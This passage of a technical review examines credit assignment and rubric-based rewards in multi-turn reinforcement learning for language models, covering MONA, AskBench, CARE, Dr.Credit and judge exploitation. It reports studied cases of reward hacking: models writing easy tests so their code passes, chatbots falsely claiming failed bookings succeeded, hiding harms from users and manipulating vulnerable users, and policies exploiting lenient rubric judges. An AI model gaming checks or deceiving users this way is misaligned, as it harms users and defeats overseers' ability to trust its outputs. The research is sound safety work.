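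| Tests | Test-quality score | Share passed later | Credit with later reward | Credit without later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| All with the same answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the test-writing turn credit for the later reward, the model learned to write easy tests. The measured reward rose to a high level, but the programs did badly on the separate tests. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the test-writing turn no credit for the later program, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. They ran each method with ten random seeds and present the results as training curves, which show the direction of the effect clearly but not its precise size.

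The comparison is convincing because both methods used the same model, problems and rewards. The model tried easy tests during training under both methods, but adopted them only under ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the starting point was artificial. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected what the model tried. In early versions of the experiment, the model rarely attempted any hack, and both methods produced safe policies.

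### Replacing the later reward with a forecast

The alternative method is called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the output $a_t$, given the history $h_t$, to maximize

$$r(h_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k\right],$$

which is the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards. MONA instead maximizes

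$$r^I(h_t, a_t) + r^A(h_t, a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the output will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model trained to give similar judgements.

Easy tests still raise the program's score in the next turn, but the objective for writing the tests no longer includes that score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to influence later histories and rewards. The model still has an incentive to influence the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, for example by making an output sound more useful than it is.

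In the coding task, the judge's score for the tests serves as the approval. No rewards come after the program, so its objective is the same under both methods. The methods differ only in whether the test-writing turn gets credit for the program.

The overseer must forecast how useful an output will be without seeing what it leads to. Otherwise the easy tests would look useful because a high score follows them. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval perfectly predicts the future reward under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the ordinary objective. If the measured reward contains a loophole, that policy will use it, so MONA is safer only if the overseer forecasts real usefulness instead of the score.

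Much chatbot training already rewards a reply without counting the rewards of later turns. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on social chatbots that went through 15 versions, describes reinforcement learning on fixed conversation histories in which only the final reply earns a reward. A reply therefore gets no credit for making a later one easier to score, but it also gets none for helping later in the conversation unless the scorer takes that into account.

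### What short-sighted training can miss

A reward that ignores later turns can undervalue clarifying questions. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying reply but reacted to the concrete answer at the end. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The developers decided not to use its predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

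MONA rules out CollabLLM's method of scoring simulated continuations, because the reward would again depend on outcomes. An overseer would have to recognize the value of a clarifying question when the model asks it, which is easy if the user has left out a necessary detail. People can also often tell a sensible search query from a poor one before seeing the results. Information gain would not qualify as approval, because it rewards a search after its results have arrived.

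The loss is greater when nobody can explain in advance why an action will help. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because the overseer would not have approved of it. Long software tasks also raise a practical problem, because the overseer has to forecast well at every turn.

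MONA also does not prevent hacking within a single turn. In the coding task, the program could recognize each test input and return the stored answer instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones, if each turn is small enough to evaluate. They add that removing the incentive for multi-step hacks does not rule them out, because a model may find one by accident or pursue one for reasons unrelated to this training. In January 2025 they advised developers to improve monitoring before using MONA, which they intended for much more capable systems.

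Long-range rewards can bring real benefits. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, worked on Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Their value model predicts what users will do over the next messages and days, such as gaining an insight, complaining or returning to the app. In simulated conversations, the researchers generated four candidate replies per turn and kept the one with the best prediction:

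| What the choice of reply rewarded | Change in predicted retention (points) | Change in words per user message |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the app only | +0.78 | +0.36 |
| User agreement only | +1.47 | −2.40 |
| Weighted mix of 26 signals | +1.54 | −0.31 |

The most distant outcome was hard to improve directly because its predictions barely differed between candidate replies. Rewarding agreement produced 95% of the mix's gain, but the simulated users wrote less. They also expressed less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as reduced disclosure rather than better wellbeing. A policy trained on the mix then ran for three weeks with about 6,700 real users, and its seven-day retention was 2.60 points higher than the existing policy's.

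Unlike a MONA overseer, the value model learned its forecasts from what users did, so it can favor whatever brings people back, even if they are no better off. Zhu and colleagues also include signals of therapeutic progress to counter this. Their live test shows that rewards based on later behavior can work in a real product, but not whether the policy learned to use early replies to influence later signals.

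The case for crediting early turns for a later reward is strongest when the model cannot influence the scoring standard. When a coding agent has to pass hidden tests that it did not write, crediting its earlier steps for the final result teaches it to search, plan and debug, but if it writes its own tests, the same credit can teach it to write easier ones. In a conversation, the model influences the user who later rates it, so an overseer's forecast is more useful there, even if it misses some good strategies.

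### Evidence from conversations

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the closest conversational parallel to the coding task in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one two-turn setting, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training taught the chatbot to leave out the harmful consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

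Here the early advice changes the person who gives the later rating. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting is unrealistic, because it assumes that the harmful choice leads to a good experience. They also trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. But training was unstable at that length, so the result does not show that longer conversations are safe.

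Other harmful behavior in the study required only one reply. In a booking task, the chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error and gave positive feedback immediately. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them. In a therapy setting with one reply per conversation, it learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of all users, and it behaved normally with the rest.

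In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling model with a simulated patient for up to four replies per conversation. A preference model scored each reply, and every reply received the same advantage, based on the average score. The reward kept rising, but performance on a separate counseling benchmark improved and then declined.

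Multi-turn training therefore did not prevent reward hacking, even though the preference model was now given the policy's earlier replies and could have penalized repetition. But several of the habits, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient a choice of two options, had also appeared in single-turn training. Baldo and colleagues did not test whether one reply made the next easier to score, so the decline is evidence of reward hacking in a conversation but not necessarily of hacking across turns.

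The use of simulated users also limits what these experiments can show about people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares human and simulated conversations and finds that simulated users are highly sycophantic from their first response and become more so, while people change only gently. With people, a model's relationship-seeking (attempts to build a personal bond) predicted an increase in the user's own, but the simulation did not reproduce this link. A simulator without such a link could hide a strategy that works by gradually changing the user, and an overly agreeable simulator could make manipulation look easier than it is.

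Follow-up work on MONA does not fill this gap. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a small grid game in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the data released with the original paper, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of attempts, while those trained with MONA never did. Heath confirmed these figures from the stored results rather than by repeating the training.

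Heath's new experiments replaced exact approval with a learned model, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. The best run showed no hacking, but it produced the intended behavior in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. It had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment had about a million. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have had a chance to learn the hack either.

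*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) still lists multi-turn reward hacking as future work. None of these studies used live conversations with people to measure how much manipulation comes from giving early replies credit for later ratings. The coding experiment shows that the incentive can change what a model learns, but the size of this effect in ordinary dialogue is unknown.

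### What a test must contain

A test for multi-step reward hacking must be live and have at least two turns, and the first output must be able to affect the second one's score. The test also needs a measure of quality that the model can't influence, such as the separate tests in the coding task. For the booking assistant, this measure could be whether the booking exists, checked after the user gives a rating.

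The tester can then replace the early turn and check whether the later score changes. Suppose a model's program passes 95% of the tests the model wrote but only 60% of independent tests for the same problem. The 35-point gap shows that the model's tests are too easy. In a conversation, the tester could replace an early reply with a neutral one that contains the same facts, then continue both versions several times. If the original reply leads to higher ratings but no better outcomes than the neutral one, it has influenced the ratings without helping the user.

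Such a gap does not prove that training caused the behavior, since a weak model may write easy tests because it overlooks difficult cases. Models also copy their own earlier replies. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, even though the developers removed all emojis before scoring. They attribute the rise to the model imitating the style of earlier turns. To show that the incentive is the cause, the tester needs to train two copies of the model on the same rewards and give early turns credit for later rewards in only one of them. The starting model must also try the undesired strategy occasionally, or training will have nothing to reinforce in either copy.

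For conversations, the test should include users who differ in how easily a model can influence them, and report results for each group separately. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model manipulates all of them, the average over all users changes very little. Standard benchmarks may also miss the problem, since Williams and colleagues found that their harmful models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

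An evaluation that scores a single reply cannot detect how one turn influences another. In the triangle example, the ten tests are all correct and the program passes them all, so each turn earns full marks when scored separately. A fixed-history evaluation would supply tests that someone else had written. The program would fail some of them and look like ordinary bad code, with no sign that the model would have written easier tests itself. A reviewer could add a criterion for test coverage to the first turn, but only after learning to look for easy tests.

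## Extending a rubric from one answer to a whole interaction

Bhattarai and colleagues tested rubric rewards only on single answers and describe the extension to several turns as straightforward. The formula partly supports this, because it averages a judge's scores and a judge can read a transcript as well as an answer. But it doesn't specify what the judge should read or which turn should receive the score.

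When a rubric is extended to a whole interaction, each criterion has to apply to a particular turn or kind of turn. The rubric for the earlier dinner request covers meat and fish, the budget and the order of the list. If a model asks about diets, looks up two prices in separate turns and then writes a perfect shopping list, a judge that reads only the list gives it full marks. If the judge instead applies the whole rubric to each of the four turns, the question and the lookups score 0, and the average is 0.25. A model that guesses a perfect list immediately would score 1.

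The designer also has to choose when to score each turn. A question's value depends on the user's reply, and a lookup's value depends on what it returns, so a judge that scores a turn immediately lacks the most relevant information. A rubric that gives a point for asking about diets might give a second point for asking again. Finally, the designer has to combine the turn scores with the final score so that many small gains aren't worth more than a good list.

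GRPO complicates this last step because its group average estimates the expected reward at the start of the task. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a later turn should be compared with the reward the policy could expect from that point on.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes output-level rubrics, which apply to the final response, from process-level rubrics, which apply to intermediate steps. Researchers have used both kinds to train models over several turns.

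### One score for the final report

An output-level rubric avoids most of these decisions. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used one to train an 8-billion-parameter model for deep research, in which an agent searches the web over many turns and writes a long report with citations. The judge gives the final report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and GRPO assigns the resulting advantage to the whole attempt.

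The rubric changes during training, but not from turn to turn. After the policy has made several attempts at a question, another model compares them and writes new criteria. For example, if the attempts are reports that copy retrieved text word for word to make their citations look accurate, the model can add a criterion that gives copying a negative weight. Criteria drop out if all attempts score the same on them, and the criteria that best separate the attempts stay.

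*DEEPRUBRIC* starts from the evidence instead. A language model divides a topic into smaller questions, finds documents that answer them, and then writes both the research task and its rubric from that material. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}.$$

A report with a rubric score of 0.6, perfect format, a citation score of 0.5 and enough searches earns 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. The last term encourages the agent to search, but its points are added to the same total, so a useful search gets no more credit than a useless one.

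*CriPO* (2026) notes that even within a single answer, training on the total score can discourage a useful passage in a low-scoring response, and a criterion that no attempt satisfies provides no signal. When the model runs 15 searches before writing the report, such errors can occur in many more places.

Scoring only the final report still works well. Shao and colleagues raised their model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 after imitation training to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. All four benchmarks score the final response, which the training also rewarded. The gain shows that applying a rubric only to the final response can improve an agent that takes many turns, but it doesn't show which of the agent's searches improved.

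### Rewarding the right clarifying question

A rubric can also list what the model needs to find out. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built a benchmark, AskBench, from ordinary questions with known answers. In half of its 800 conversations, a language model has removed important details from the question, such as a patient's age and medical history, and the rubric lists the missing points. In the other half, the user confidently makes a false claim, for example that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin secretion, and the rubric lists the claims to correct.

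The same judge model decides whether each reply is a question or an answer, scores it, and plays the user, who reveals only what the model asks for. The reward for training on missing details is:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing points | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
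| Before the last | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Asks another question | −2.0 |

This rule specifies which turns the rubric applies to and when the judge scores them, but it counts the points in the latest question whether or not the model has already asked about them. If four points are missing, a model earns 0.8 twice whether it asks about two and then the other two, or about the same two both times. Read literally, the rule also subtracts 2 from the score for answering before the last turn, even when nothing is still missing, which would encourage an unnecessary question.

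Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each half of the benchmark. They tested each model on complete questions and in conversations of up to three turns. All figures are percentages, and "all points resolved" means the model had dealt with every item in the rubric before answering.

| Test | Original | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
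| **Single answer** | | | |
| Math500 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 72.0 |
| MedQA | 65.3 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.9 | 49.7 | 78.1 |
| BBH | 50.6 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| HealthBench, 500 conversations | 52.6 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| **Conversation, missing details** | | | |
| Correct answer | 33.2 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
| All points resolved | 21.4 | 67.9 | 80.7 |
| Unnecessary question | 0.3 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| **Conversation, false claims** | | | |
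| Correct answer | 44.3 | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| All points resolved | 18.8 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Unnecessary question | 0.8 | 21.0 | 46.3 |

The conversations improved in the way the reward was designed to encourage, but resolving more points did not always lead to better answers. The copy trained on false claims corrected far more false claims than the other copy but gave fewer correct answers. It also asked an unnecessary question in almost half of these conversations.

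Some single-answer gains are suspiciously large. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to ask questions raised its MedQA score to 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3% on the same test. The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded these answers, so a program should compare the chosen options with the answer key before anyone relies on the result.

The models may also ask questions too readily. On IN3, a set of requests for agents, the version trained on missing details asked for clarification on 94.1% of the vague requests, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 17 vague and 8 clear requests, so the size of this side effect is very uncertain.

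A stricter version of AskBench allows one question and then requires an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately in 387 of 400 conversations about false claims and scored 1%, compared with 84% under the ordinary rules. The strict version mainly measures whether a model keeps to the required order.

AskBench scores intermediate turns as well as the final answer, so it can show that a model asks about more of the missing points. The experiments do not isolate the effect of rewarding those questions, because no comparison model was rewarded only for its final answer. Zhao and colleagues also did not test other reward values. Different judges agreed on 96–98% of final verdicts but only 60–80% of the scores for earlier turns.

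### A new rubric for every turn

The missing points in AskBench stay the same throughout a conversation, but someone seeking emotional support may want comfort at first and practical help later. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write a new rubric before every reply. The method, Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution (CARE), always uses three dimensions: understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings, and helping them move forward. The weights and detailed criteria change with the conversation.

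The reward for a reply is

$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar{s}_d,$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$ and $\bar{s}_d$ the average score on its criteria. In one of their examples, about a possible breakup, the weights are 0.40 for understanding, 0.35 for feelings and 0.25 for moving forward. A reply that scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 earns 0.20 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.58. Suppose the user then starts to blame themselves and the weights become 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. A reply with the same three scores now earns about 0.67, so rewards from different turns are not directly comparable. CARE deals with this by generating six replies to the same message and scoring all of them against one rubric.

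*SocialRL* (2026) also uses new criteria at every turn, but the judge writes them and grades the current reply in response to a single prompt. It can therefore grade two replies to the same message on different criteria, and it may choose criteria that suit the reply it has already seen.

Huang and colleagues trained the rubric writer on about 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. A rubric earned a higher reward if it favoured the reply people preferred. On 166 new pairs, the finished rubrics favoured the preferred reply 59.4% of the time, the other reply 29.1% of the time, and neither in the rest.

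They then used the rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model for support conversations. On SentientBench, a live test with simulated users, the reward made an enormous difference:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing preference model, no rubric | 22.9 |
| Rubric writer without training on human preferences | 28.2 |
| Changing weights, fixed criteria | 41.6 |
| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.2 |
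| Changing weights and criteria | 91.4 |

The detailed criteria appear to matter more than the weights. But the fixed version used only six general criteria, and a more carefully written fixed rubric might have come closer.

SentientBench and EMPA test support across whole conversations, not just in a final answer. Their absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. The model trained with CARE scored 95.8 on EMPA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 38.4 with GPT-5.5, although it beat the earlier methods with both judges. Fifteen annotators with a background in psychology chose its replies 51.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% and 23.9% for two earlier methods. The annotators judged single replies to sampled conversations, so their choices measure the quality of a reply but not its effect on later turns.

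It is less certain that the changing priorities match what users need, because the preferences came from annotators rather than from people seeking support. CARE also keeps no record of progress, so when a user already feels understood, another reply can earn points for the same reassurance unless the rubric writer accounts for this when reading the conversation.

### Reusable criteria for the process

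Writing new criteria for each turn or task takes a lot of work and can make them inconsistent. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects criteria that apply to many search tasks, such as stopping once the evidence is sufficient. A language model derives these criteria by comparing better and worse attempts, and they are dropped during training when they no longer separate attempts or agree with answer quality.

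A judge compares pairs of complete attempts on two of these criteria, and each attempt gets one process score. ARBOR subtracts the group average from this score, multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the reward for the answer. Although the criteria concern the process, every turn in an attempt still gets the same advantage.

The main benefit comes when all attempts have the same outcome. Suppose four attempts give the right answer and have process scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Ignoring ARBOR's reduction of negative adjustments, their rewards become 1.025, 1, 1 and 0.975. The usual GRPO formula then divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is only 0.018, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The process score therefore determines the whole update when outcomes are equal, and the factor of 0.1 limits the judge's influence only when they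 differ.

In training with an 8-billion-parameter model, the process scores reduced the share of groups with identical rewards from 40.7% to 23.4%. Average accuracy on four question sets rose from 56.9% with GRPO to 61.1%. Reusing the criteria accounted for 2.6 points of this gain, measured against a version that discarded them after one use. All four sets are scored on the final answer, so the results don't show whether the judge picked the better search process. ARBOR also isn't designed to identify which turn made a search better.

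Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRubric*, do divide the credit. Their agents work with images, code and web searches. They store reusable skills, each with instructions for the agent and a matching rubric for the judge. For each criterion, one model selects the turns that might be relevant. Another then decides whether the whole attempt met the criterion and how responsible each of those turns was. The process advantage of turn $t$ is

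$$A^{\text{proc}}_t = \text{clip}\left(\sum_c w_c\left(\bar{\alpha}_{c,t}\,\hat{s}_c + \omega\,\Delta\varphi_{c,t}\right), -\delta, \delta\right).$$

Here $\hat{s}_c$ is the attempt's result on criterion $c$ relative to the group, $\bar{\alpha}_{c,t}$ is the turn's share of responsibility, and $\Delta\varphi_{c,t}$ is the change in support for the criterion during that turn. The weight $\omega$ puts the two terms on a similar scale, and the limit $\delta$ prevents extreme values.

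Suppose half of the attempts identify a building correctly, so success gives $\hat{s}_c = +1$ and failure gives −1. If the judge assigns three-quarters of the responsibility to zooming in on a sign and one-quarter to a later search, these turns get +0.75 and +0.25 in a successful attempt, or −0.75 and −0.25 in a failed one. The progress term reduces the penalty for zooming in if the zoom revealed something useful before a later mistake. Like other rewards for changes in progress, it gives no extra reward for repeatedly making and undoing progress, provided that the judge links the criterion to the turn that undoes it.

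Adding these turn scores to GRPO raised average success on eight benchmarks from 11.5% to 13.6% with one model and from 23.7% to 25.5% with another. Updating the skills and rubrics during training raised the averages further, to 17.9% and 28.8%. The turn scores account for about a third of the total gain over GRPO. Seven of the benchmarks score the final answer as right or wrong, and the other uses a rubric. Success rates alone can't show whether the method credits the right turns, but Jiang and colleagues also report analyses that support how it assigns credit.

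### Credit only for new evidence

In deep research, an agent can visit several relevant pages that all contain the same facts. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rubric for the final report to reward the agent for what each page adds towards meeting each criterion, so the first page with those facts earns more than later pages that repeat them.

For every criterion $k$, the method keeps a history $H_{t,k}$ of the supporting points that the agent has found before turn $t$. The history starts empty. When the agent opens a page, the judge compares its contents with the history and gives a contribution $g_{t,k}$ of 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for a partial clue or 0.5 for strong new evidence. The credit for the visit is the sum over the criteria, with a maximum of 1:

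$$c_t = \min\left(1, \sum_k g_{t,k}\right), \qquad H_{t+1,k} = H_{t,k} \cup \Delta H_{t,k},$$

where $\Delta H_{t,k}$ contains the new points. The criteria's weights in the final rubric do not enter this sum, so evidence for a minor criterion can earn as much as evidence for a major one.

A search earns the credit of the pages it found that the agent later opened. It also earns 0.1 for each criterion that a search snippet supports, if the agent never opens the snippet's page. A search's total credit cannot exceed 1.

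All credits from non-final turns in a group then go through the usual normalization, and the result joins the outcome advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A^O_i + \frac{c_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The final report gets only the outcome advantage $A^O_i$.

Suppose the task is a report on a city's congestion charge, and the rubric covers traffic, air pollution and the effect on poorer residents. The agent's attempt has an outcome advantage of +0.5. Turn credit across its group has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

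| Turn | Result | Credit | Process advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | Links to pages A and B | 0.7 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| Visit A | Traffic figures (0.5), a hint about pollution (0.2) | 0.7 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| Visit B | The same figures and hint | 0 | −1.33 | −0.83 |
| Search 2 | Link to page C, useful snippet about poorer residents | 0.6 | +0.67 | +1.17 |
| Visit C | Detailed pollution measurements | 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.83 |
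| Report | – | – | – | +0.50 |

Page B gets no reward because page A already supplied its evidence, so training makes the agent less likely to visit page B, even though the report was better than average. If scoring ignored the history, page B would also get a reward of 0.7. With the same group mean and standard deviation, its total advantage would be +1.50, and the agent would learn to collect duplicate evidence.

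Checking a fact in a second source is sometimes good research, so the judge's instructions allow a much stronger source or an important qualification to count as new. An ordinary second source that confirms the first still earns zero.

The normalization can also penalize useful late pages, because Dr.Credit compares all pages with the same average. Early pages can easily add something because the history is empty, while later ones can only fill gaps, so a late page that supplies the last missing fact may get a negative process advantage. This could help explain why the agent's attempts shortened from about 13 turns to 8 during training. Some of that reduction is probably useful, but the method can't distinguish a turn with little left to find from a poor choice of page.

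### What the results of Dr.Credit show

Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,505 research attempts. They then trained one copy with the final reward alone and another with Dr.Credit, using the same questions, final reward and number of updates.

| Benchmark | Imitation only | GRPO, final reward only | Dr.Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric, held-out questions | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.6 |
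| ResearchQA | 69.2 | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepResearchBench | 40.3 | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| ResearchRubrics | 40.9 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| Average | 52.4 | 58.2 | 61.7 |

The final reward accounts for 5.8 points of the improvement and the turn credits for another 3.5. The comparison is well controlled, and the gain appears on all four benchmarks. Three of them use judge models other than the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the policy merely learned to score well with that judge. The results do not include repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance.

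With parts of the method removed, crediting only page visits produced an average score of 59.7. Also crediting searches for the pages they found raised the average to 60.4, and adding snippets raised it to 61.7. Crediting searches this way may therefore matter less than its prominence in the design suggests. On ResearchRubrics, it lowered the score from 48.6 to 47.2, though adding snippets then raised the score above 48.6.

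Passing credit back to every earlier turn, with a discount of 0.95 per turn, reduced the average from 61.7 to 59.9. A search that found a page is clearly connected to that page, but most other earlier turns are not.

On the three benchmarks used for this comparison, Dr.Credit averages 65.5 and GRPO 62.0. When the judge no longer sees the history of what the agent has already found, Dr.Credit's average falls to 62.5, only half a point above GRPO. Scoring pages against the rubric therefore helped very little without that history.

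Both kinds of reward contributed. When research turns received only the process advantage, the average on these benchmarks fell by 2.3 points to 63.2, still above GRPO's average. The final reward apparently helps the agent choose evidence that it can turn into a good report.

The four benchmarks score only the final report, not individual searches or page visits, so better results do not prove that the turn credits were correct. Even if the judge often credited the wrong page, the credits might have improved the reports by discouraging repetition and leaving more of the agent's limited context for new material.

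Zhu and colleagues had the judge score the agents' visits on 128 questions, both with and without the history. The GRPO agent made 668 visits and the Dr.Credit agent made 365, where one visit can open up to two pages. Among the contributions that looked strong without the history, 20.9% fell to zero for GRPO once the judge saw it, compared with 12.0% for Dr.Credit. This is consistent with the claim that the Dr.Credit agent learned to avoid duplicates, but the same model supplied both the training credits and these scores.

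With a limit of eight research turns, Dr.Credit scored 67.7 on the held-out questions, higher than GRPO scored with any limit up to 14. Changing the credit values left the sign of at least 96.6% of the combined advantages unchanged in the reported settings. The exact values therefore matter little for the training signal, though the judge's decisions could still be wrong.

People could check those decisions by comparing a page with the history and marking what was new. A more direct check would be to remove one page from an attempt and have the agent write the report again several times. If pages with high credit matter, removing them should lower the rubric score more than removing pages with low credit. Zhu and colleagues ran neither check. Removing a page would measure its value for the report, while restarting the search from the same point would also show whether the agent could have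 found the evidence another way.

The extra scoring needed about 29 judge tasks per attempt. Training still took 15% less time, 64 hours instead of 75, because the attempts became shorter and the judge worked while other attempts were still running. The judge ran on separate machines, so the shorter training time does not mean that less total computation was used.

### How much of the extension is straightforward

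The extension is straightforward if the rubric continues to apply to one final output. The criteria, the judge's task and the weighted average can all stay the same, and GRPO can compare the totals as before. Shao and colleagues show that this is enough for a large improvement. A rubric that assigns credit within an interaction requires new decisions, and the existing designs make them differently:

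| Design | What receives its own score | Can the same progress earn credit twice? | Role of the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu and DeepRubric | The final report | Not applicable | Supplies the main reward |
| AskBench | Each question and the final answer | Yes | Has its own reward on the last turn |
| CARE | Each reply | Depends on the new rubric | No separate reward in the rubric formula |
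| ARBOR | The whole attempt | Depends on the comparison | Joins the process score before normalization |
| SkillRubric | Each turn | Not in the progress term | Joins the turn scores as a separate advantage |
| Dr.Credit | Each search and page visit | No, if the judge recognises it | Joins the turn scores as a separate advantage |

These differences can substantially affect results. In Dr.Credit, with the same rubric and judge model, the gain over GRPO is either 3.5 points or half a point, depending on whether repeated evidence counts again.

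The solution from deep research also doesn't transfer directly to conversations. Dr.Credit's history only grows, which is reasonable while an agent collects facts for a fixed question. But in the dinner conversation, the user might reduce the budget from 60 to 40 euros after the model has found suitable prices. Some of the earlier progress then no longer counts, and it may be right to ask about the budget again. A rubric for such conversations needs a way to withdraw progress as well as record it. SkillRubric's measure can fall when support for a criterion weakens, but its tests involve agents with tools, not users who change their minds.

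## Whether rubric scores can be trusted over several turns

Scoring a conversation with a rubric requires a judge to score many turns correctly, but judges already make systematic mistakes on single answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated mistakes by the judge from omissions in the rubric.

### Credit given by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three judges from different companies then scored the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the two scores came from the judges. In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones before training. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%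 in both subjects.

Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. For example, if the new credits have a total weight of 20 and all three judges reject credits worth 13, the rate is 65%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Medical models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini to a similar degree, so the problem is not limited to small models.

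The exploitation rate is imperfect because it also counts verdicts that flip at random as new credits, and these make up a larger share of new credits once real learning slows. But results on HealthBench, which was not used in training, support the finding. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its highest score at update 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

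A language model sorted the 53,447 mistaken credits by type. In 36% of them, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as a drug without its dose. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left incomplete, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

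### Faults the rubric does not mention

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Its ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
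|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded verified accuracy or the absence of a fault. Training raised the share of presence criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its result on the accuracy and fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

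The ratings without a rubric are not a neutral measure of quality either. The judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it partly explains why the judges preferred the original model's shorter answers. Each configuration also had only one training run.

### Easy points in place of a critical one

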